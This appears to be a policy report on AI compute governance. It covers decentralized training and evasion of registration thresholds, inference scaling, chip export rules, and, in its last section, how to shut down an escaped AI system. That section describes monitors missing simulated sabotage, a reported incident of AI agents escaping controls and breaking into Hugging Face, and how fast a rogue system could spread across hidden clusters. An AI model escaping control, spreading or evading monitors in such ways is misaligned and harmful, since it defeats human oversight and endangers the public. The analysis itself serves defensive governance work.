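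Working in step also makes a run fragile, since one broken chip can hold up all the others. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million has a failure every 13 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, simulates such a cluster. The cluster did useful work only 40% of the time, even though it could regroup around failed chips. When the chips were split into 16 groups that didn't wait for one another, the figure rose to 86%. Large companies therefore have their own reasons to develop training methods that don't keep every chip in step, and those methods also help people who want to scatter their chips.

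### Training apart, then averaging

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, on its own share of the text, for many steps.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the round began.
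4. The sites average those changes, update the shared model and begin again.

If the sites exchange changes every 500 steps instead of every step, they send 500 times less data, and tests of DiLoCo showed only a small loss of quality at that interval. Developers can also compress what they send by rounding the numbers and holding back the smallest changes until they add up to enough to send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose developers exchanged changes every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. Together these cut the traffic about 4,400-fold, which would reduce the 5,000 years above to a little over one year.

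The price is efficiency. Copies drift apart while they train alone, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, pictures two copies descending parallel valleys, so that their average lies on the hill between them. By Epoch AI's reading of the experiments, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, a 1.5-fold loss. If every further eightfold increase cost the same again, a run on 10,000 sites would need

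1.5^(ln 10,000 ÷ ln 8) ≈ 6

times as much compute as a single data center to produce an equally good model. Larger models seem to suffer less from drift, but nobody has published a test anywhere near that many sites.

DiLoCo also requires each site to hold the whole model. Some developers instead give each computer a few of the model's layers and pass the intermediate results from one computer to the next. Small machines can then take part, but they have to send data at every step. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, by Snewin, describes how the startup Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters this way on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips around the world. Each transfer would have taken about five seconds without compression, which cut the time a hundredfold. Machines dropped out so often that some averaged their changes to the model with only a tenth of their peers.

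Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, is easier to spread out. Most of the computers only have to produce attempted solutions, and they can do that with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they don't know whether the scattered training caused this.

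### A few big sites or many small ones

Large companies already train models across several data centers because they can't get enough electricity in one place, not because they want to hide. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported in November that power and cooling limits were pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centers. This multi-site training uses dedicated links to join a few very large sites.

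Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The sites would share their updates to the model after every batch, as in ordinary training. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Such a run could reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times what Grok 4 used. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power, because every added link can fail and every site needs its own permits.

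All of this would be hard to hide. The smallest of the 23 sites would draw 300 megawatts, more than a third of San Diego's average power use, and each link between sites would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for frontier training, even across several sites, according to Transformer, and a government can monitor what so few companies buy. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that fears of losing track of frontier training were overstated. But the rules have to apply to the whole training run, because a company could get around a limit on each data center by splitting the run among several.

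Decentralized training joins many small groups of chips over ordinary internet connections, and it may not be visible to satellites. Kryś and colleagues instead distinguish training coordinated by one organization from training in which a community contributes machines without a central coordinator. This distinction is useful for thinking about who is responsible, but it doesn't show how easy the training is to detect. If a company or government secretly ran hundreds of small sites, the network would have one owner, like Google's, but be as hard to spot as a crowd of volunteers.

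### How far internet training has come

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. But the compute used to train them had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year, and Epoch AI calculates that it would close around the middle of 2031.

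Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible but doubts that anyone will gather enough chips for it this decade. One precedent for pooling scattered computers is Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about half the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Even this overstates its capacity for training, which is a very different kind of work, as Kryś and colleagues point out. The other precedent is Bitcoin, whose network runs on about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money would buy a data center capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

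The comparison with Bitcoin is about financial incentives, since its specialized machines can't train a model. People buy those machines because they expect a return. A training network that paid its members well could become far larger than one that relied on volunteers.

Some networks do pay contributors. The Covenant-72B project let anyone with suitable hardware help train its model, and rewarded them through a blockchain called Bittensor. A program checked whether each contribution improved the model's predictions and rejected those that looked copied or careless. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 in an average round. In a typical round, the chips trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, so they were training 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a smaller model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet in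 2024, the figure was 82%.

Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues report that it scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 on most of the other tests. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use it in 2023 or 2024.

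The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Colossus 2 could repeat it in about 11 minutes. In May 2026 Rahman still listed it as the largest published run of the DiLoCo type, and it does not exceed the range Epoch AI had given for 2025. On the published evidence, the gap hasn't begun to close this year.

Cruz points out in *Orion-100B* that each participant also needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which rent for about $50 an hour. That keeps nearly everyone out of a supposedly open network. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, instead splits the model into layers, and in 2026 it ran a 100-billion-parameter model on 48 older chips spread over five American data centers. The chips trained about 65% as fast as they would have in one place, or about 53% counting the time they spent synchronizing. But Macrocosmos stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save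 money. Although Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, its training used only about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 700 times less.

It is also unclear how decentralized these networks are. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April, alleging that its co-founder Jacob Steeves still had authority over the network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves denied having the power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). If Covenant AI is right, a government that wanted to stop a training run would have someone to contact, whereas a network that no one controlled would have no single point where it could be shut down.

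### The price of staying unregistered

These networks recruit in public, which a developer trying to break a rule would not do. Rahman, who works at MIRI, modeled a developer trying to break a rule. In the model, each site has at most 16 H100s, the limit above which MIRI's proposed treaty would require registration, and the sites communicate over ordinary broadband. The hardware for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's ceiling, would cost about $1.6 million. It would cost $31 million to pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion to pass California's threshold of 10²⁶.

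The cost rises steeply because each additional site contributes less. Drift increases with the number of copies, and a small site can hold only a fairly small model, which learns less and less from extra text. The $3.8 billion run would pass 10²⁶ FLOP, but its model would be only as good as one from about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary, well-planned training. That is about half the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B and 4% of that used for Grok 4. For sites this small, the paper's figures don't support Rahman's conclusion that scattered training could produce models as capable as the current frontier.

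The figures are uncertain. Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more sites. The estimates also assume that the developer has up to two years and as much fresh text as it needs. Rahman is confident that scattered runs could cross the thresholds, but much less confident about the exact numbers above 10²⁶.

This hardly matters for today's laws, which don't cap compute. Nobody would spend $3.8 billion to escape a Californian law whose penalties reach $1 million. It would matter much more under a treaty that banned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, because many companies and some individuals can afford $1.6 million.

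### Finding scattered sites

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by the burden they would place on everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low |
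| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. Watching internet traffic is unlikely to reveal a small training site, because most traffic is encrypted and such a site needs no more bandwidth than many households already have.

Chip tracking should work better against scattered training than against an ordinary data center. Scattered training wastes compute, so an evader must obtain and hide more chips to get the same result. If many registered chips stopped reporting their locations at once, investigators would know something was wrong. The weak point is again the stock of older chips, which are more useful to an evader now that training methods can mix different kinds of chip.

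MIRI's treaty counts only how fast a site can compute, but the site's memory determines how large a model it can hold. Rahman would close this gap by also requiring registration of any site with more fast memory than 16 H100s have (1,280 gigabytes). An evader would then have to train a smaller model or split a larger one between sites. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of an illicit 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Few legitimate users would be affected, since a standard eight-chip server has only half that much memory.

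Auditors would check company accounts for the hardware purchases. A run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would need about $441 million worth of hardware, which is hard to buy without leaving financial records. Banks already look for customers who split large transactions to stay below a reporting limit, and auditors could look for companies that split their chip orders. Rented hardware is harder to detect. Kryś and colleagues warn that low-communication methods make it much more practical to divide one run among several cloud companies.

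A big scattered run also needs people to install and repair machines in hundreds of places, and any of those people might report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reports of chip smuggling, and Rahman wants a parallel program for secret training runs. Inspectors who found one site might find evidence there that led to the rest. But they would need to search every suspected site at once, because training with methods like Google's continues when some sites go offline.

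Nearly all of these measures work better against a large training run than a small one. Someone who spends $1.6 million needs few sites and few staff, and makes no purchase that an auditor would find unusual.

### Volunteers, companies and states

For now, volunteers and startups do this kind of training. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that the leading startups had raised about $145 million. Their aims are mostly legitimate. They want a counterweight to the biggest companies, and scattered training might let people contribute private data without handing it to anyone. But they usually publish their models' weights, so they could keep spreading new abilities even if the large companies stopped releasing open-weight models. They are easy to find because they have to advertise for members, and so far they have stayed small. Even Covenant-72B used about half the computation that MIRI's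 treaty would allow with approval.

A large company has little reason to train over the internet while it can build efficient data centers. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to adopt any improvements the startups make and stay ahead. They also think export controls will remain useful, because low-communication training changes how chips can work together but doesn't reduce the number a model needs. A ban on large runs could tempt a company to scatter its chips, but hundreds of employees would have to keep the secret.

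States are the most likely to succeed. They can afford the hardware and intimidate informants, and Rahman rates no countermeasure above medium against them. But a state may do better with a single hidden data center. If it put the 66,000 smuggled H100e from the earlier example in one, it would get around ten times the useful training of Rahman's $3.8 billion network, for roughly $2 billion at gray-market prices. A state would scatter its chips mainly if it expected satellites or spies to find any large site. It would then have to accept a much weaker model or wait for algorithms to improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to match Grok 4 about three years after its release.

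## What changes when compute moves from training to inference

Laws and treaty proposals mostly count the compute used to train a model. Since 2024, though, developers have also made models more capable by letting them run longer on each question. Training compute is therefore a less reliable measure of what a model can do, and the chips that run the model matter more.

### Longer answers and repeated attempts

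A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so the simplest way to apply more compute to a problem is to let the model write more tokens. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes a long draft in which it tries an approach, checks the steps and often starts again. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first well-known example. Its scores on a difficult mathematics contest rose as it used more compute on each problem.

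A model can also attempt a problem many times. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 1% of them has about a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once in 300 attempts. This helps only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. That is easy for a program meant to break into a test server, but much harder for a hundred designs of a new drug. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, expects extra inference to help most where people can check the answer, and on tasks that take people a long time.

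Ord also gives a rule of thumb, based on studies in which ten times as much inference improved results about as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. If *T* is a model's training compute and *m* is the factor by which its inference increases, it performs like a model trained with

*T* × *m*^0.7 FLOP

Under this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule is very rough. Many methods stop benefiting from more inference at some point, and Ord doubted that a model at the level of GPT-4 could use most of a 100,000-fold increase. But that point was already rising in early 2025, when OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

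### How inference becomes training

Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempted solutions, which is inference. Suppose that a model with *N* parameters makes ten attempts of equal length and the developer trains it on the best one. For each token in an attempt's length, generating all ten takes 10 × 2*N* = 20*N* FLOP and training on the best one takes 6*N*, so inference makes up 77% of the compute.

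Generating text takes up a larger share of the chips' time than of their calculations, because chips usually spend more of their time waiting for data when they generate text. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in ordinary training and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning.

Exempting inference from a limit on training is risky. A developer could produce millions of worked solutions on chips approved for inference, and then need only a short period of recognizable training for a model to learn from them.

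The European Union's AI Act covers part of this problem. Its preamble counts all the computing meant to improve a model before deployment, including the production of synthetic training data, and the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on how to add it up. But the total excludes the computing users consume after release. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds no mention of inference in the European threshold, the revoked American one or Britain's voluntary code. Even the most detailed technical defense of the European threshold that Ansari reviews leaves open how to enforce rules on inference.

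Ord describes how inference and training can build on each other. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, started with a network that suggested moves at random. A search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead and found better moves than the network suggested alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict those better moves and repeated the process with the improved network. After 72 hours, the program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. By the end of training, the network played about as well as a human professional without using search, and far better than any human when it used search.

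In early 2025, nobody knew whether the same loop would take language models as far, since most work, unlike Go, has no clear winner. Ord worries that a company could improve its models a great deal in private because, on Ord's reading, the EU AI Act requires oversight only once a model is deployed. Matteo Pistillo, whose work Ansari reviews, reads the Act as also covering models used inside a company, with narrow exceptions. Even on that reading, regulators have hardly worked out what a company must do about the inference it runs internally.

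### How companies divide their compute

The available figures mix estimates, press reports and plans, and the only ones for 2026 are plans.

| Company and period | Research and training | Serving users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Epoch AI estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) | Press reports |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $32 billion (64%) | About $18 billion (36%) | Company plans |
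| OpenAI, through 2030 | $440 billion (66%) | $225 billion (34%) | Company forecast |

Epoch AI derives Anthropic's split from reports of its training costs and profit margin. OpenAI's $32 billion comes from a forecast from early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The other $18 billion is the rest of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI committed to compute for the year. OpenAI's plan may already be out of date, because the company is now on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

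Anthropic reportedly spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Neither figure separates research from serving users.

Spending on inference is growing, but not simply at the expense of training. OpenAI's bill for running its models quadrupled in 2025, and the company still planned to spend about two-thirds of its compute budget on research and training. But much of that research is itself inference, because it includes reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data.

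The training runs that thresholds count use a small part of AI companies' compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12% and 23%. If OpenAI's share stayed at 10% in 2025, when research took half of its compute, the final runs used about 5% of its total compute. These shares measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of computing operations is probably somewhat higher.

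### Equal training, unequal risk

As Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out in 2024, a training threshold is appealing because it picks out the few models that might be dangerous without covering the rest. Inference scaling makes the threshold less reliable for this purpose. Two models might each be trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, but one answers after 1,000 tokens, while the other has learned to make good use of 100,000. By Ord's rule, the second performs like a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above California's threshold, although both used the same training compute.

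The amount of inference compute a single model uses can also vary widely between users. Ord points out that OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference. A regulator who knows only how a developer trained the model can't know how much inference compute a customer will use.

Ord expects the shift to reduce some dangers. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference for each task, its developer can run it on only 1% as many tasks when it is first ready. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give researchers and governments time to study them. Stolen and open-weight models would also be less useful, because whoever ran them would have to pay for the inference. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes the same case more cautiously and expects the importance of open-weight models to fall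 only "somewhat".

That caution is sensible, because the protection depends on how many questions someone wants to ask. Take a reasoning model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and give one question 10,000 times the usual 1,000 tokens. The ten million tokens take

2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

A server with eight H100s could do this in about an hour and a half at a tenth of its peak speed, if it ran many attempts in parallel. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the rental would cost $17 to $34. Inference costs high enough to hold back a company that wanted to replace a million workers would not hold back a criminal who wanted one working attack.

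Ord was also writing when leading developers reportedly saw little benefit from training runs much larger than GPT-4's. But developers have since scaled up training along with inference, so the frontier models that Ord hoped would be slow and expensive to run have also had much more training than in Ord's scenario.

### Running many copies takes chips

Training costs about 6*N* FLOP per token and inference about 2*N*. At equal utilization, the chips that trained a model on *D* tokens can therefore generate

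6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* tokens

in the same time, whatever the size of the model. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training chips could generate about 47 trillion. If the training took 90 days, that would be enough to keep 120,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second around the clock. Utilization is usually lower in inference, and at half the training rate the chips could run only 60,000 copies. If each task also took 100 times as many tokens, those copies would do as much work as 600 did before.

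Control of hardware may limit deployment more than training. A developer who rents or smuggles enough chips for a 100-day training run keeps the model even if a government finds the chips on day 101. But running the model for millions of users takes chips every day, so a government can still reduce the number of copies long after training ends by closing cloud accounts or cutting off new hardware.

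This matters most in a race between states. Huawei's Horinger data center could in principle repeat Grok 4's training run in a few months. But at a tenth of its peak speed, it could run only about 400,000 copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, while Colossus 2 could run more than five million. If military or economic power comes to depend on how many copies a country can run, China's shortage of chips will hurt it more than the seven-month gap between Chinese and American models suggests. A shortage of chips would also limit a misaligned system that had escaped onto stolen servers and needed long computations to do its best work.

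Chips for inference are already scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments for future compute and infrastructure at $542 billion or more. The company is unlikely to have made those commitments if it expected to need fewer chips.

Existing rules make little direct use of this. A cap on the size of a training run leaves a company free to run as many copies of the model as its chips allow. To limit deployment, a government has to control the number of chips or what their owners do with them, and it has to measure the right property of the chips.

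### The H20 and the choice of measure

The American export rule of October 2023 rated chips mainly by total processing performance, the measure that the November 2026 rule on remote access also uses. The 2023 rule covered chips of the H20's kind from a score of 2,400, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below that, at 2,368.

| | H20 | H100 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 15% |
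| Fast memory | 96 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 4.0 terabytes | 3.35 terabytes | 119% |

To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read all 70 gigabytes 57 times a second and the H100 48 times, so with a single user the H20 generates tokens about a fifth faster, even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed.

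The H20's advantage disappears when many people ask short questions at once. A chip can read the model's parameters once for a whole batch of users, so as the batch grows, arithmetic eventually limits its speed. On these specifications, the H20 reaches that point at about 37 users and the H100 at about 295. Long reasoning helps the H20 again, because for every new token the chip must also fetch that user's earlier text, and it can't share that work across users.

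China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the United States began to require a license. Epoch AI estimates that their computing power equals that of around 220,000 H100s. This estimate counts 8-bit operations, by which each H20 has 15% of an H100's computing power, so it implies about 1.5 million chips. By memory bandwidth, the same chips equal nearly 1.8 million H100s, or eight times as many. The April 2025 license requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips, so the government had recognized the problem by then. After the restriction ended, China itself limited imports.

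Nvidia had done much the same with the H800, when the first rule limited link speed. Both times, officials set a limit, Nvidia designed a useful chip just below it, and customers in China received a lot of hardware before the officials changed the rule. Any published limit encourages chip designers to do this. A rule covering every chip that exceeds any one of several limits, on arithmetic, memory and links, would leave designers less room but would also catch more ordinary products.

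The right measure of a chip depends on what a government fears. Arithmetic speed and links between chips matter most for large pretraining runs, while memory matters more for running many copies of a model. A government that cares only about training still can't ignore memory, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, which the H20 does well.

The same problem affects any agreement that counts chips in H100e. By Epoch AI's figures, the world's capacity to run AI agents has grown much faster than its 8-bit compute. A country that kept to a fixed H100e limit could still have run more agents by replacing old chips with new ones.

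### Repairing the thresholds

Critics of training thresholds have proposed several things to count instead or in addition.

| What triggers the rule | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute, including inference | Models that many people use heavily | One dangerous question |
| A company's size or research spending | Unreleased models and experiments | Small developers, secret state projects |
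| Results of capability tests | Dangerous abilities from any source | Abilities that testers fail to draw out |
| Size of the deployment | Large numbers of copies | A model on a private server |

The sum of a model's training and inference compute would mostly measure its popularity. A popular service soon uses more compute than its model's training did, even if its answers are harmless. The $34 question from the earlier example would add less than a millionth to the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

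A deeper difficulty, according to Ord, is that a training threshold regulates dangerous objects, while a threshold that included inference would have to regulate how people use them. He suggests covering models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, plus those above a lower level, such as 10²⁴, if their developers have trained them to benefit from long inference. That distinction was reasonable in February 2025, but leading developers now routinely train their models to reason, so the rule would come close to a single threshold of 10²⁴, which DeepSeek-V3 passed in 2024.

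A threshold based on companies would fit the spending figures better, since most research compute goes to work other than the final training run. A regulator could require any company that spends above a set amount on AI research to report its experiments and unreleased models. California already uses revenue to decide which developers must publish a safety framework. But a threshold high enough to spare small companies could miss important ones. Z.ai spent about $216 million on research compute in the year to mid-2025, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. By October 2026, one of its models led all open-weight models in Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Z.ai has probably increased its spending since, but a billion-dollar threshold would have exempted it while it was catching up.

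Capability tests measure the danger more directly than a training compute threshold does, and they catch models that stay below the threshold through the methods Ansari lists, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of an existing one. But inference scaling makes the tests harder to trust. A tester who gives a model 1,000 tokens per problem may find nothing, while an attacker who allows ten million finds a working exploit. Regulators would need to set a minimum amount of inference for each test and repeat the tests as tools and methods improved. Testing also has to wait until there is a model to test, whereas a regulator can apply a compute threshold before a training run starts.

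Rules on the size of a deployment would take advantage of the need for chips to run each copy of a model. Heim and colleagues, in work that Ansari reviews, argue that cloud companies could help governments by securing systems, keeping records, checking customers' claims and enforcing rules. They had training in mind, where a few identifiable customers book thousands of chips for months. Inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs, and reading them would intrude on users' privacy. A rule based only on the number of chips serving each model would avoid most of that intrusion, but it wouldn't reveal what the copies were doing.

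Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. But none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards. These measures therefore work best on commercial services whose operators cooperate.

Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen, which seems right because a regulator can apply them early and fairly cheaply. Company spending could serve as a second trigger, so that a developer wouldn't escape testing by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The test results could then determine how many copies of a model a cloud company may host without further approval. The regulator would need to be able to run expensive tests itself, because a developer that chose the inference budget for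 its own tests could make almost any model look safe.

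## Shutting down or destroying data centers as a last resort

A developer can miss a dangerous ability in testing, or find it and release the system anyway. If the system then acts against people, the last resort is to turn off the computers it runs on. This is easy with a single server, but much harder once copies are running in places nobody knows about.

### The steps of a shutdown

To shut down a system that has escaped control, people have to notice the danger, decide to act, reach the machines, cut their power or network connection, and confirm that no copy is running elsewhere. The times in the table are rough estimates, based partly on the cases below.

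| Step | Who acts | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Developer or cloud company | Minutes | Weeks, or never |
| Decide | Company staff, or officials and a court | 30 minutes | A week or more |
| Reach the machines | Cloud company or data center operator | Minutes | Days, if nobody knows where they are |
| Cut power or network | Data center operator or utility | Minutes | Days, while backup generators run |
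| Confirm | Developer and investigators | Days | Never with certainty |

If each step had an independent 90% chance of working, all five would work only 59% of the time. The real odds could be worse. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) warns that a capable hostile system would try to make several steps fail at once, for instance by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown.

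Noticing misbehavior may be the weakest step. Anthropic uses AI to watch for sabotage by its own models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company tested this monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. Across ten trials, the monitor never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so ordinary misbehavior might be easier to spot.

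People can decide faster when stopping is the default. OpenAI changed its procedures after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI built the system knowing how that incident had unfolded, and the next one may be different.

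Governments would probably take longer. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a crisis exercise in which people playing senior American officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack. They didn't learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible until the second turn, set about a week later. The designers chose that interval, so it doesn't measure how long identifying the attacker would take. Still, participants found they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response.

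Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut the power to an escaped AI system. If the companies involved refused to act, the government would probably have to go to court. Disconnecting a data center from the grid might not shut it down, because backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. A data center's operator can switch off the machines more directly, but someone first has to know which data center is running the system. Colgan and colleagues imagine a firm that adapts a licensed model and runs it on rented machines. The original developer has no control over those machines, and the firm sees only false records of what its system is doing.

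Confirming that a shutdown has worked could take the longest. Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containing a system from neutralizing it in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. A contained system can do little harm while networks or data centers are off, but a surviving copy could restart when they come back on and pose the same danger again, having learned from its failure. Restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" would help. Replacing the affected equipment would be more reliable, but few governments would want to pay for it.

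A system could spread faster than people complete these steps. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes less than six minutes to cross a 10-gigabit connection. Gaining the use of suitable machines would take longer, and nobody knows how much longer. If the number of sites running the system doubled every *d* days, then after *T* days there would be

2^(*T* ÷ *d*) sites

If the number of sites running the system doubled every day, a company that reacted in 30 minutes would have one site to shut down. A government that took a week would have 128, and one that took two weeks would have over 16,000. If the number doubled every week instead, there would be only four sites after two weeks. Responding within the first hours or days could therefore be more effective than a very powerful response later.

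### How many chips a runaway system would need

An escaped system needs far fewer chips to run than its developer needed to train it. An H100 at a tenth of its peak speed could run about five copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each writing 50 tokens a second. The world has AI chips equivalent to roughly 50 million H100s.

| Copies running at once | H100e needed | Share of the world's compute |
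|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.0004% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 0.04% |
| 10 million | 2 million | 4% |

A thousand copies running around the clock would work as many hours as about 4,000 full-time employees. Their achievements would depend on the model, and each copy might take a very long time on hard tasks. But 1,000 copies of a system that was good at hacking or fraud would be a serious problem, and they would need only about 25 servers, which could be in different places.

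Nobody has counted the sites that could host such a group, but there are probably thousands. The world's stock of AI chips could fill at most 500 data centers of 100,000 H100e each, which a few governments could watch. But if just 2% of the stock were in clusters of about 200 H100e, there would be 5,000 such clusters. The five American giants could check their own data centers for unauthorized work, but that would leave roughly 30% of the world's compute unchecked, enough for more than 70 million copies.

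Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes. The mildest affect at most one data center. The next shut down whole clusters or cloud regions and parts of the network. The most extreme shut down power grids and factories, which could threaten billions of people's food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher expects responses to jump abruptly from the first class to much wider measures, because a system that has reached two or three sites has probably reached many.

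### RAND's study of worldwide options

If an AI system is running all over the world, turning off particular data centers may no longer be enough to stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. It leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center, so it covers a situation in which hardware control has already failed.

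The most destructive measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so it would take around 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Data centers might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold. Power grids are more exposed, and losing them could hurt people more than it hurt the AI. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

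Shutting down the internet could slow a system's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. Vermeer considers disrupting how networks find routes to one another, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and disconnecting the physical links. The United States has most influence over the directory, since nine of the 12 organizations that run its central servers are headquartered there. But other computers keep local copies, so many lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable system might not need the names. The physical network has more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, too many to disconnect quickly. A shutdown would also deprive banks, emergency services and the military of systems they depend on, and people would have to fight the AI without the internet.

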